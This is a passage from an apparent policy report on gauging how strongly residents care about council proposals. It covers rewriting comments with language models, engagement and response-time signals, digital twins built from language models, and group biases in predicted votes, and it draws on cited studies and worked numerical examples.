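Having a model rewrite all comments in plain, standard English before scoring them might reduce any distortion caused by wording, but it could also change their content. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, and analysed the results with 57 measures. They excluded two models whose output was barely legible. The other four shortened the essays by roughly 5% to 37% on average but made the very short texts about 40% longer, apparently by adding detail to thin arguments. In a consultation, details that the resident never supplied could raise or lower the score.

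The tone changed too. With Llama 3.1, nearly half the rewrites became noticeably more negative and just over a quarter became more positive. The threshold was a 20% change from the original tone, so even a slight shift counted for a text that began near neutral. The shifts largely cancelled out, so the average barely moved. Where students had cited references, the model sometimes invented more. Even so, two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrites 79% of the time. An official who saw only the rewrite would have little reason to suspect a problem.

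Huber and Niklaus asked a model for better arguments. A newer model told to change only the style would probably alter less, but even a change of style can weaken a comment. For example, "I strongly oppose the closure" has much less force than "you'll close it over my dead body". Rewriting may also fail to remove the original differences, because Zhou and colleagues found that models' replies tended to repeat weak organisation and vocabulary in the request.

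Helping people while they write gives them a chance to object to changes. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which participants drafted public comments with or without a language model. The model made writing easier and raised the comments' quality ratings at every level of education, but it didn't improve participants' understanding of the policy. Less educated people may therefore write comments good enough for officials to take seriously without closing the gap with more educated people. The ratings also don't show whether a comment expressed how much its writer cared.

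A council that wants to try rewriting comments should keep the originals and first score both versions for some residents who have also rated how much the outcome matters to them. It should adopt the rewrites only if they bring the scores closer to those ratings, especially for people who write little or with difficulty. After that, a large difference between a comment's two scores is a good reason for an official to read the original.

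## Reading intensity from clicks, replies and viewing time

A night-shift nurse who never writes to the council may still open its page about her bus route, read for four minutes and tap through to the new timetable. The council's website can record all of this without asking her anything. Time is scarce, so people presumably spend it on what they care about, and reading or clicking doesn't require good spelling or a large vocabulary.

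But people click for many other reasons. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that users may reply to an item because it makes them angry, click on it to find out more, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. People also click out of habit or because they have free time. The nurse's retired neighbour, for example, may read every new page on the council's site over breakfast.

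The design of the page also affects what people do. A link at the top usually gets more clicks than the same link at the bottom, and default settings can matter even more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes. When users had to switch the option on, 0.72% did so. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. Neither figure is a reliable measure of what users wanted, because the default had such a large effect.

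A number shown beside a comment can change which comment people choose. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had a language model rate how constructive comments were. Participants picked the comment the model rated higher 50.9% of the time when they saw only popularity scores, and 68.5% of the time when they also saw the model's ratings.

### Weighing many signals against one trusted signal

Platforms usually combine predicted clicks, replies and shares using weights that somebody has to choose. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to learn the weights from data instead, using Twitter (now X) as their test case. They treated value as a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly but affects several things that can. In their model, a user either values an item or doesn't.

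The method needs one signal, the anchor, whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. Twitter had a "See less often" button, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They rejected "favourite" as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. The method then works as follows:

1. The designer draws a network showing which behaviours depend on value and which depend on one another. A user has to open a notification before replying, for example.
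2. The designer fixes the meaning of the anchor, here a zero chance that the user values the tweet.
3. The platform counts how often each combination of behaviours occurs. Twitter used three days of data on notifications.
4. The designer supplies what the counts can't show. The Twitter model assumed that users value half of all notifications. It also needed to know how often people open notifications they do and don't value, which the researchers estimated roughly by comparing randomly sent notifications with ones an algorithm had picked.
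5. Software solves for the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it.

A small example shows how the anchor determines the weights of the other signals. Suppose a council sends residents 1,000 posts about local plans and assumes that residents want half of the posts. Residents press "see less often" on 50 posts, which must all be unwanted. They had clicked a link in 16 of those 50, or 32%, so the method infers that they clicked in 32% of all 500 unwanted posts, or 160. Residents clicked links in 400 posts in total, so the other 240 must be wanted.

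| | Clicked a link | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 dismissed posts | 16 | 5 |
| Inferred for all 500 unwanted posts | 160 | 50 |
| Recorded for all 1,000 posts | 400 | 200 |
| Left over for the 500 wanted posts | 240 | 150 |
| Chance that the resident wanted the post | 60% | 75% |

A reply therefore counts for more than a click. If the council had assumed that residents want 70% of the posts, the chance that a resident wants a given post would be 76% after a click and 85% after a reply. A reply would still count for more, but the percentages depend on the council's guess about the share of posts residents want.

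The result depends on people treating the unwanted posts they dismiss just like those they don't dismiss. Suppose instead that residents usually click the link before deciding to dismiss a post, so that 45 of the 50 dismissed posts have clicks. The method would then give an estimate of 450 clicks on unwanted posts, more than the 400 recorded on all posts, which would leave minus 50 clicks for the wanted posts.

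Similarly, a simple model at Twitter that assumed behaviours were related only through value produced mostly negative probabilities. A second model included the steps the app required but left out people's tendency to open a notification before dismissing it. Adding that link changed the results completely.

| Behaviour | Chance of value without the link | Chance of value with the link |
|---|---|---|
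| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Staying on the tweet for more than 6 seconds | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Since the starting assumption was 0.5, the second model treated a click as evidence that the user did not value the tweet. The full model could also account for context. A long spell in the app raised the estimated chance that the user valued the tweet to 0.91 if they had come in through the notification, but only to 0.64 if they were already in the app.

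Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the final model by whether its results looked sensible, and did not compare them with users' own answers. That is weak evidence, because they had revised the network when earlier results did not look sensible. The 0.93 for replies is particularly doubtful, because they themselves list angry replies as an example of engagement without value, and someone in the middle of an argument may not want to hide the tweet. In the council example, if residents had actually replied to 120 unwanted posts but rarely dismissed a post they were arguing about, the table would look the same, but the true chance for a reply would be 40%.

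The model also estimates whether a user values an item at all, which is different from how much they value it. A resident may be almost certain to value a reminder about bin collections without caring strongly about it.

### What people click and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Everyone rated tweets from both feeds, so the comparison doesn't depend on which kinds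 of people choose which feed.

The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
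| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets only | +0.37 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking kept people on the platform longer. For political tweets, however, it was worse than date order at finding what people said they wanted. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only two weeks.

The audit's relevance to a consultation depends on what its participants were asked. Somebody who replies angrily to a tweet about closing the library may want no more tweets like it and still care a great deal about the library, though the reply could equally be about the tweet's author. The audit is a strong reason not to treat engagement as approval, but a weaker reason to doubt that engagement shows which issues matter to people.

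People's stated wishes can also introduce bias. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, used a measure closer to intensity. They gave 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react instinctively. The participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them by how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. As with credits in quadratic voting, a coin given to one post could not go to another. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions while scrolling showed no such preference.

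The study can't show how common this gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one. Only four of the 38 people who got that far were excluded for this reason, but the test for a gap was easy to meet. People met it if they reacted to a low-quality post and had given that kind of post no more than one coin, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25. Besides using different types of measurement, one task asked for quick reactions while the other asked people to reflect on an ideal, which may have encouraged respectable answers.

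In a second task, the participants arranged posts into a feed for an imagined user. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. That ranking reflected the reactions of the posts' original audience, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about the participants' own behaviour.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reordered people's real feeds according to their values. Users chose how much weight to give to values such as caring and achievement, and a language model labelled the posts for those values. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Some of the difference may come from labelling errors, and a broad value such as caring is much less specific than a view on a particular bus route.

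The review by Cunningham and colleagues grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants generally found that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions better predicted whether users would keep coming back. For instance, a long comment was a better predictor than a short one, and a bookmark was a better predictor than a casual reaction. The same ranking would be a sensible first guess for intensity, but the participants were not measuring intensity.

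Short-term behaviour can be a poor guide to later behaviour. When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and risen above the level in a comparison group.

Many platforms also survey a sample of users about particular items, asking for example whether a post was worth their time, and train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2, although some models did better. The models could use data on the content, the user and past engagement, so even a company with extensive data on behaviour may predict poorly how a particular person would answer.

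### How far to trust behaviour

The best argument for using behaviour is that saying you care takes little effort. Rating a proposal as extremely important takes a second, whereas reading a long planning document takes an evening. Participants in the platform workshop also found that ratings bunched near the top of the scale, a familiar problem, and that small changes in wording could alter the answers considerably.

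Engagement-based feeds also give people something they will spend time on. In experiments in 2020, moving users to a largely chronological feed reduced their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. At least some of the lost time was probably worth something to the users, though habit may explain part of the drop.

People often act against their considered wishes. One of the young adults in the 2026 study liked a conspiracy theory post and then got many similar posts they didn't want. A survey would have let them say so. Platforms offer buttons for this, but on most platforms no more than a few percent of people use any control beyond following accounts.

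Behaviour also depends on how much time people have. Suppose the nurse has ten minutes online and spends four of them reading about the bus route, while her neighbour has two hours and spends 12 minutes on it. The neighbour seems to care three times as much if we compare total time, but the nurse seems to care four times as much if we compare shares of time (40% against 10%). The share is fairer to the nurse, but it doesn't show which of them cares more, because it also depends on what else each wanted to read.

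A small fraction of users typically produces most of the engagement on a platform, so raw totals mostly reflect that fraction. Unequal participation distorts these totals as it does written comments, and automated accounts can inflate them. A council would do better to use behaviour to decide whom to ask. If many residents keep returning to the page about a bus route but never comment, the council would learn far more from a one-question survey on that page than from another month of visitor numbers.

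### How quickly people choose

Unlike a long viewing time, which suggests interest, a long delay before choosing between two options suggests that the person hardly prefers one to the other. Response times are very easy to collect. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), even experiments that weren't designed to study them have time stamps that reveal them.

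Psychologists usually explain the pattern with the drift-diffusion model. As a person compares two options, evidence for one or the other builds up in a noisy running total. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred option at a speed *v*, which represents how much more the person values that option. They answer when the total reaches *b* on one side or −*b* on the other, so *b* represents their caution. The model predicts:

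chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*bv*))

average time = (*b* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*bv*)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *bv* grows. Without the response times, only the first formula can be used. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which analysts also use to score texts in pairs. The table gives the predictions for three people, with times in the model's units.

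| Person | *v* | *b* | Chooses preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Nearly indifferent and hasty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.49 |

The second person's preference is ten times as strong as the first's, but on average they answer only about twice as fast. The third person answers as quickly as the second but hardly cares which option wins.

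In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that if everyone is equally cautious, choices and response times together can reveal a group's average strength of preference, which choices alone can't. This works even if each anonymous person answers only once. Their method counts each answer for or against an option, with a weight that depends on how long the answer took.

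The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With samples of 5,000 choices, the method's preference estimates matched the target at 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but tiny, and the target was an estimate based on each participant's choices.

The method fails when people differ in caution, because its estimate of *b* moves towards the value for the least cautious person in the group, however many people answer. Differences in reading speed cause a similar problem. An analyst can estimate reading time and subtract it if everyone needs the same time to read the options. But if slow readers need ten seconds longer than fast ones, and each person answers only once, the analyst can't tell a slow reader from someone who is undecided. People who have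 limited literacy or are reading in a second language would then seem to care less.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by comparing times only within one person's answers and only between texts of similar length. They used simulations based on the drift-diffusion model to measure how well the estimated strengths correlated with the true ones.

| Method | Everyone equally fast | People differ in speed |
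|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Times ranked across everyone | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Times ranked within similar groups | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When people differed in speed, ranking response times across everyone worked worse than ignoring the times. A more careful version also failed on real data from 227 annotators who compared pairs of AI-written answers, where adding response times did not produce a better model of their preferences. The recorded times included filling in other ratings and writing justifications, which may have hidden any useful signal, so a simpler task might give a better result.

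Reading habits probably add more noise. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study, followed annotators' mouse movements as they compared two texts and found that some people re-read much more often than others. They did not re-read more when the two texts were closer in meaning. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose, apparently to check it before submitting. This checking adds time without showing doubt.

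A council could still compare one resident's times across several short, similar questions, timing only the choice. But a quick answer shows that the resident clearly prefers one option, not that the outcome matters to them. The man with firm views on the town hall clock would answer at once, though he doesn't mind losing, while the mother lying awake over the school merger would take so long that she would seem hardly to care.

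## Building digital twins and testing whether they keep strong preferences strong

A council that has no comment, click or survey answer from the night-shift nurse could query her digital twin, a language model used to predict her answers. The twin can respond at any hour to any proposal, including ones the nurse has never heard of. It has to predict that she opposes cutting her bus route, and also rate the loss as much worse for her than for a neighbour who takes the bus twice a year.

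### What goes into a twin

Developers build twins from four kinds of material, which they often combine:

- A demographic profile gives the model a few facts, such as age, income, region and party. It is cheap, but two people with the same profile get the same twin.
- A record of past answers shows how the person responded to other questions. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset, has answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences.
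- An interview transcript lets people describe their lives in their own words. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on people's real answers, instead of adding them to the prompt.

The developer then gives the model a question and its possible answers. The twin can vote for one option, give a rating, or estimate how likely the person is to choose each option.

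Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, compared several ways of building digital twins. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. When the model had all the available information, a script of past questions and answers worked better than a written portrait of the person. Letting the model reason first helped it rank people on each question but didn't bring its answers closer to the ones people gave. The least informative quarter of the past answers added little.

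The best twins had an accuracy of 0.79. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. The highest correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.59.

### Twins that deliberate

On *Habermolt*, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. The user can set how often the agent looks for new deliberations. If the memory seems to cover a deliberation's topic, the agent writes an opinion, sometimes proposes a statement for everyone to agree on, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform picks a winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs.

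The rule uses only the order of the statements, so the nurse's agent can put "keep the night bus" first but can't record that she finds every alternative far worse. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking. Until an agent updates its ranking, the platform treats its user as lukewarm about the new statement, even if that user would love or hate it.

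Opinions that agents wrote from memory also resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who agree to an interview may hold more unusual views. Still, the model's default answers seem to have replaced some of what users thought. Users can correct anything their agent writes, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one.

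Agents can also argue over how to divide a budget. The result carries more information about strength of preference than a ranking does, because every increase for one priority has to come from another. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents representing simulated people held 5,947 such deliberations over four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's own preference when that person had told their agent to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. An agent could therefore move the budget toward the preference of someone who barely cares, by arguing harder or running on a more persuasive model.

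The researchers then tried the process with 746 real participants. On a ten-point scale, satisfaction averaged 7.6 when people argued for themselves, 6.9 when an agent argued for them, and 6.1 when a single model wrote the budget after interviewing them. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled". Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since users of the AI companion in the study by Quan and colleagues felt understood even when its estimates of their feelings were wrong.

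### Good averages, blurred individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of whether twins match the people they represent. In 19 new studies, 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
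|---|---|---|
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic profile only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The past answers hardly improved accuracy but did help the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar profiles rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only the profile might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which gets the order right, but each answer is still off by one point.

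The study identifies five distortions. The twins stayed too close to the generic model, relied on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, leaned towards certain views (such as trust in technology), and behaved more rationally than people do. Staying too close to the generic model matters most for estimating how strongly people care. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results.

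Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. On 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, average accuracy was between 68% and 72%. But correlations on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins did better at reproducing which questions each person answered high and which low, but this is easier because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone. The higher a person's answer, the more the twin tended to underestimate it relative to its other errors.

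Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, assessed how well twins predict the average answer to a question separately from how well they predict each person's difference from that average. They reanalysed four datasets, splitting every answer into these two parts. In all four, predicting the average for everybody was more accurate than using the twins. Predicting the average requires other people's real answers, though, which a council may not have.

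Some deviations are noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions again about four weeks later, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than reflecting a general habit of answering high or low. The twins recovered about 10% of the question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

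The nurse's feelings about one bus route are question-specific in the same way. A council's twins might recover somewhat more than a tenth of the question-specific part, because the tested twins recovered about a quarter of it on ten questions about support for policies and almost none on the rest. The council's twins would still miss most of what distinguishes her from other residents.

In 2024, Park and colleagues published the study that did most to raise hopes for twins. They reported that twins built from interviews matched people's answers to a major American social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. They have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Twins with both an interview and survey answers now choose the same option as the person 72.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for people answering again, which gives a relative score of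 92%. But always choosing the most common answer would match 59.3% of the time, a relative score of 75%, and twins with only a demographic profile do barely better.

Rich personal information clearly helped in this study, much more than in the one by Peng and colleagues, probably because the material was closer to the test questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Kinzinger and Hartmann's high correlation may have a similar explanation, because their test questions came from the same household survey as the twins' past answers. An interview about the nurse's life would help her twin if it covered how she gets to work.

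### Four experiments by a polling company

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments by Verasight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that digital twins can't replace them.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Profiles of 1,500 real respondents, three questions, GPT-4o mini | About 4 points off on approval of President Trump; wrong side ahead on housing rules |
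| Added voting history, a view on tariffs, written reasoning and GPT-5 | Some questions improved and others got worse |
| Simulated answers for 2,000 respondents to 52 questions on six topics, GPT-5.2 | Average error of 14.5 points |
| 1,000 profiles from census data with estimated political attitudes, 16 questions, GPT-5.4 | Average error of 6.6 points |

Errors are measured in percentage points, based on the share of people choosing each answer. In the fourth experiment, the simulation came within 2.1 points on presidential approval, about as close as a repeat poll might come. On awareness of recent events in Venezuela, it was off by 12.8 points. It also pulled Democrats' and Republicans' answers towards an even split, which hid much of their disagreement.

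The last experiment tested group estimates more than twins, because it didn't simulate real individuals. Its results agree with those of academic researchers who don't sell surveys. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) calculates how many randomly chosen people would give as good an estimate of a group's answers as a model does. On older surveys, GPT-6 Astra was as accurate as a sample of 21 people, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a sample of 23, which a council could telephone in a day or two.

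### Why a narrow spread matters most for intensity

Researchers measure the narrowing, or variance compression, by dividing the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of people's answers to the same question. A ratio of 1 means the twins vary as much as the people do. Ahn and colleagues found typical ratios of 0.49, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.99 in the four datasets they studied. Park and colleagues found 0.70 for demographic twins and 0.87 for twins built from an interview and survey answers. The older GPT-4o showed little narrowing with demographic profiles alone, so newer models don't automatically do better.

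Narrowing does little harm when a council only wants an average or a count of people for and against, but it does much more when a few people's strong preferences are supposed to outweigh many people's weak ones.

Suppose a proposal would benefit 20 residents by 9 points each and harm 80 residents by 2 points each. The gains total 180 and the losses 160, so the proposal passes under a rule that adds up strengths. Now suppose the twins predict everyone's stance correctly but move every strength 60% of the way towards the average of 3.4. The 9s become 5.64 and the 2s become 2.84. The totals are then about 113 and 227, so the proposal loses by about two to one.

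Much milder shrinkage is enough to change the result:

| Share of the spread that remains | Total gains | Total losses | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 160 | Wins |
| 87% | 165 | 175 | Loses |
| 70% | 146 | 194 | Loses |
| 40% | 113 | 227 | Loses |

The result flips once the remaining spread falls below about 91%. The 87% and 70% figures match the ratios Park and colleagues found, but those ratios describe survey answers, and nobody knows whether preference strengths would shrink by the same amount. The example is also a close contest, so it would take more shrinkage to flip the result if the minority were larger or its preference stronger.

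The result also depends on which number the twins shrink. Suppose each twin gives a single rating from −10 to 10 that combines stance and strength. The twins' ratings drift towards the model's estimate for a typical person, which may differ from the residents' true average of 0.2. If that estimate is −2, or mildly opposed, and every rating moves 60% of the way there, each 9 becomes 2.4 and the −2s stay where they are. The proposal then loses by 160 to 48. Shrinking the ratings towards 0.2 would instead leave the proposal ahead, because moving values towards their own average doesn't change their sum. It is realistic to worry that the model's estimate will be off, because the twins' average answers in the study by Peng and colleagues were typically about a third of a standard deviation away from people's.

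Widening the spread doesn't solve the problem if the wrong people get the high scores. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, fine-tuning raised the typical ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, but the twins became less than half as good at predicting question-specific deviations. Zhang and Ma found that forcing the twins' answers into the same distribution as people's lowered the correlations between the two sets of answers. In the example, twins that produced the right number of 9s and 2s but assigned them at random would have the correct spread, but the expected totals would be 68 and 272, which is worse for the minority than the shrunken scores.

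Fine-tuning worked better for Park and colleagues. Their fine-tuned model's answers were less distorted and more accurate than those of Claude Opus 5.5. But the model was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test, so a council would first have to put its questions to some residents directly.

### Tests that come closer to strength

Most tests of digital twins reward getting the direction of an answer right and barely penalise errors in strength. On a five-point scale, a twin that answers "somewhat opposed" for someone who is "strongly opposed" still has an accuracy of 0.75. A few studies used tasks in which strength, or something like it, mattered more.

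In *Generative AI voting* (2024), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras had models vote in place of residents of Aarau, a Swiss city that let the public choose local projects to fund. Some ballots asked for a rating of each project from 1 to 5, and others gave voters ten points to distribute. Across ballot types, the models' choices agreed with residents' only 28% of the time in a trial survey and 6% in the real vote, compared with 84.5% in two-way American elections. The Aarau ballots offered many more options, so the lower agreement doesn't show that the models had trouble judging preference strength. The measure also compared only the order of projects, not how far apart their scores were.

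In the same study, people's preferences stayed 97% consistent when the ballot format changed, while GPT-4o mini's stayed 74% consistent. A stand-in whose preferences change when the ballot format changes is a poor source of intensity scores, though newer models may be more consistent.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) tested both direction and amount in shopping, as brand choice and quantity bought. Several models predicted how promotions would affect people's choice of brand, with correlations above 0.85. They were worse at predicting how much people would buy, and no model reproduced the spread of quantities as well as a baseline that ignored the promotions. Someone may buy six cans because they have a large family, so quantity isn't the same as intensity, but the models lost the differences in amount that an intensity score needs.

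Twins also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, where the strongest answers are. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared twins with people on a questionnaire about distrust of the health care system. The twins' answers clustered more tightly than people's, and the twins seldom chose the extreme options. A twin could easily report mild distrust for a patient whose distrust is strong.

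A model may do better when people state their priorities themselves. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The voters had given their positions on taxes, immigration and climate change from 1 to 11, and rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received these numbers and recommended a party for each voter. The researchers compared its advice with a calculation that chose the party with the smallest total of:

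importance × distance between the voter's position and the party's

Suppose a voter's position is 4 on taxes, with an importance of 1, and 2 on climate, with an importance of 5. Party A's positions are 9 on taxes and 3 on climate, and Party B's are 4 and 6. If we add up the gaps between the voter and each party, B is closer, with a total of 4 to A's 6. If we multiply each gap by the issue's importance before adding, A is closer, with a total of 10 to B's 20.

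Gemini's recommendation matched the calculation for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the calculation recommended it to about 19%. Gemini also rarely recommended the smaller left-wing party Die Linke. In most mismatches, the two recommended parties were on the same side of politics. The calculation relied on experts' estimates of the parties' positions, and Gemini may have placed the parties differently, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini mishandled the voter's priorities.

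A match doesn't show that the model used the importance ratings, either. For many voters the nearest party is probably the same with or without the ratings, so a model that ignored them would still match the calculation. One could check this by shuffling each voter's ratings among the three issues and asking again. If the advice rarely changed for voters whose best party should change, the model would be using people's positions without weighing how much they care about each issue.

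## Which voters are misrepresented when predicted votes are added up

A council adds up predicted votes to get totals for the whole town or for groups such as renters, pensioners or night workers, and it rarely needs to know how a particular resident would vote. Scattered errors have little effect on these totals, but errors that lean the same way across a group can change them.

### The group error

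The group error measures the size of that bias in predicted votes:

group error = predicted share in favour − reported share in favour

Suppose a model predicts how 1,000 residents would vote on a new night bus.

| | Residents | Predicted correctly | Really in favour | Predicted in favour | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 800 | 85% | 400 (50%) | 400 (50%) | 0 points |
| Night workers | 200 | 85% | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | −15 points |
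| Everyone | 1,000 | 85% | 520 (52%) | 490 (49%) | −3 points |

Among the day workers, the model makes 60 mistakes in each direction, which cancel out. Among the night workers, all 30 mistakes count supporters as opponents. The night workers therefore appear to oppose the bus, although they back it by three to two, and the town's narrow majority for it disappears from the predicted total. Accuracy is 85% in every row, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

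A model's accuracy only loosely limits the error in a group's predicted vote share. If the model predicts 85% of the group's votes correctly, the share can be off by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, depending on how many of the mistakes cancel out.

### Three presidential elections

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) measured group errors for Americans who had reported their 2012, 2016 or 2020 vote in a long-running election survey. The samples for those years contained 3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 people, all of whom had chosen one of the two main candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each person's vote from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The profiles left out party loyalty; including it would have made the task much easier.

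Both models predicted between 80% and 86% of individual votes correctly, and about 85% in 2020. Claude's total for the whole sample was never more than 3.1 points off. Its errors for large groups were much bigger, as the table shows. A minus sign means the model predicted too few Democratic votes.

| Group | Model | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
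| Men | Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| Women | Claude | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school or less | Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| High school or less | Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Men in these samples voted Democratic less often than women, but Claude's predictions made the gap about three times too wide, and Llama's made it 2.3 to 3 times too wide. A model can exaggerate a gap like this and also give answers that vary too little, as the digital twins did. If it gives every man a typical man's answer, for example, it makes men too similar to one another and too different from women.

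Errors by race were less consistent. The largest was in 2020, when both models put the Democratic share among Native Americans more than 13 points too high, though the sample had only 89 of them. For Black voters, both models were within a point that year. In 2016, none of Claude's errors for racial groups was statistically significant. Errors were larger for some combinations of traits than for either trait alone. Predictions for Hispanic men, and for Hispanic voters with no more than a high school education, were repeatedly 15 to 22 points below the real Democratic share. Some of those subgroups had fewer than 50 people, so the exact figures are unreliable.

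The study covers two models and one country, and Llama-3.1-8B is small and old. The models may also have seen published breakdowns of these elections during training, in which case they would predict these votes more accurately than votes on a new local question.

### Removing gender, education or race

Qi and colleagues first gave the models profiles containing a single label, to see how they used each one. Claude assigned every member of a group to the same candidate in all 20 repetitions. When the profile gave only gender, the predicted gap between men and women was 18 times the real one. The full profile weakened this stereotype but did not remove it.

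The researchers then did the reverse, removing one label from the full 2020 profiles. The table shows the size of the errors, in points, before and after the removal.

| Label removed | Model | Largest group error | Average group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Claude | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
| Gender | Llama | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | Claude | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
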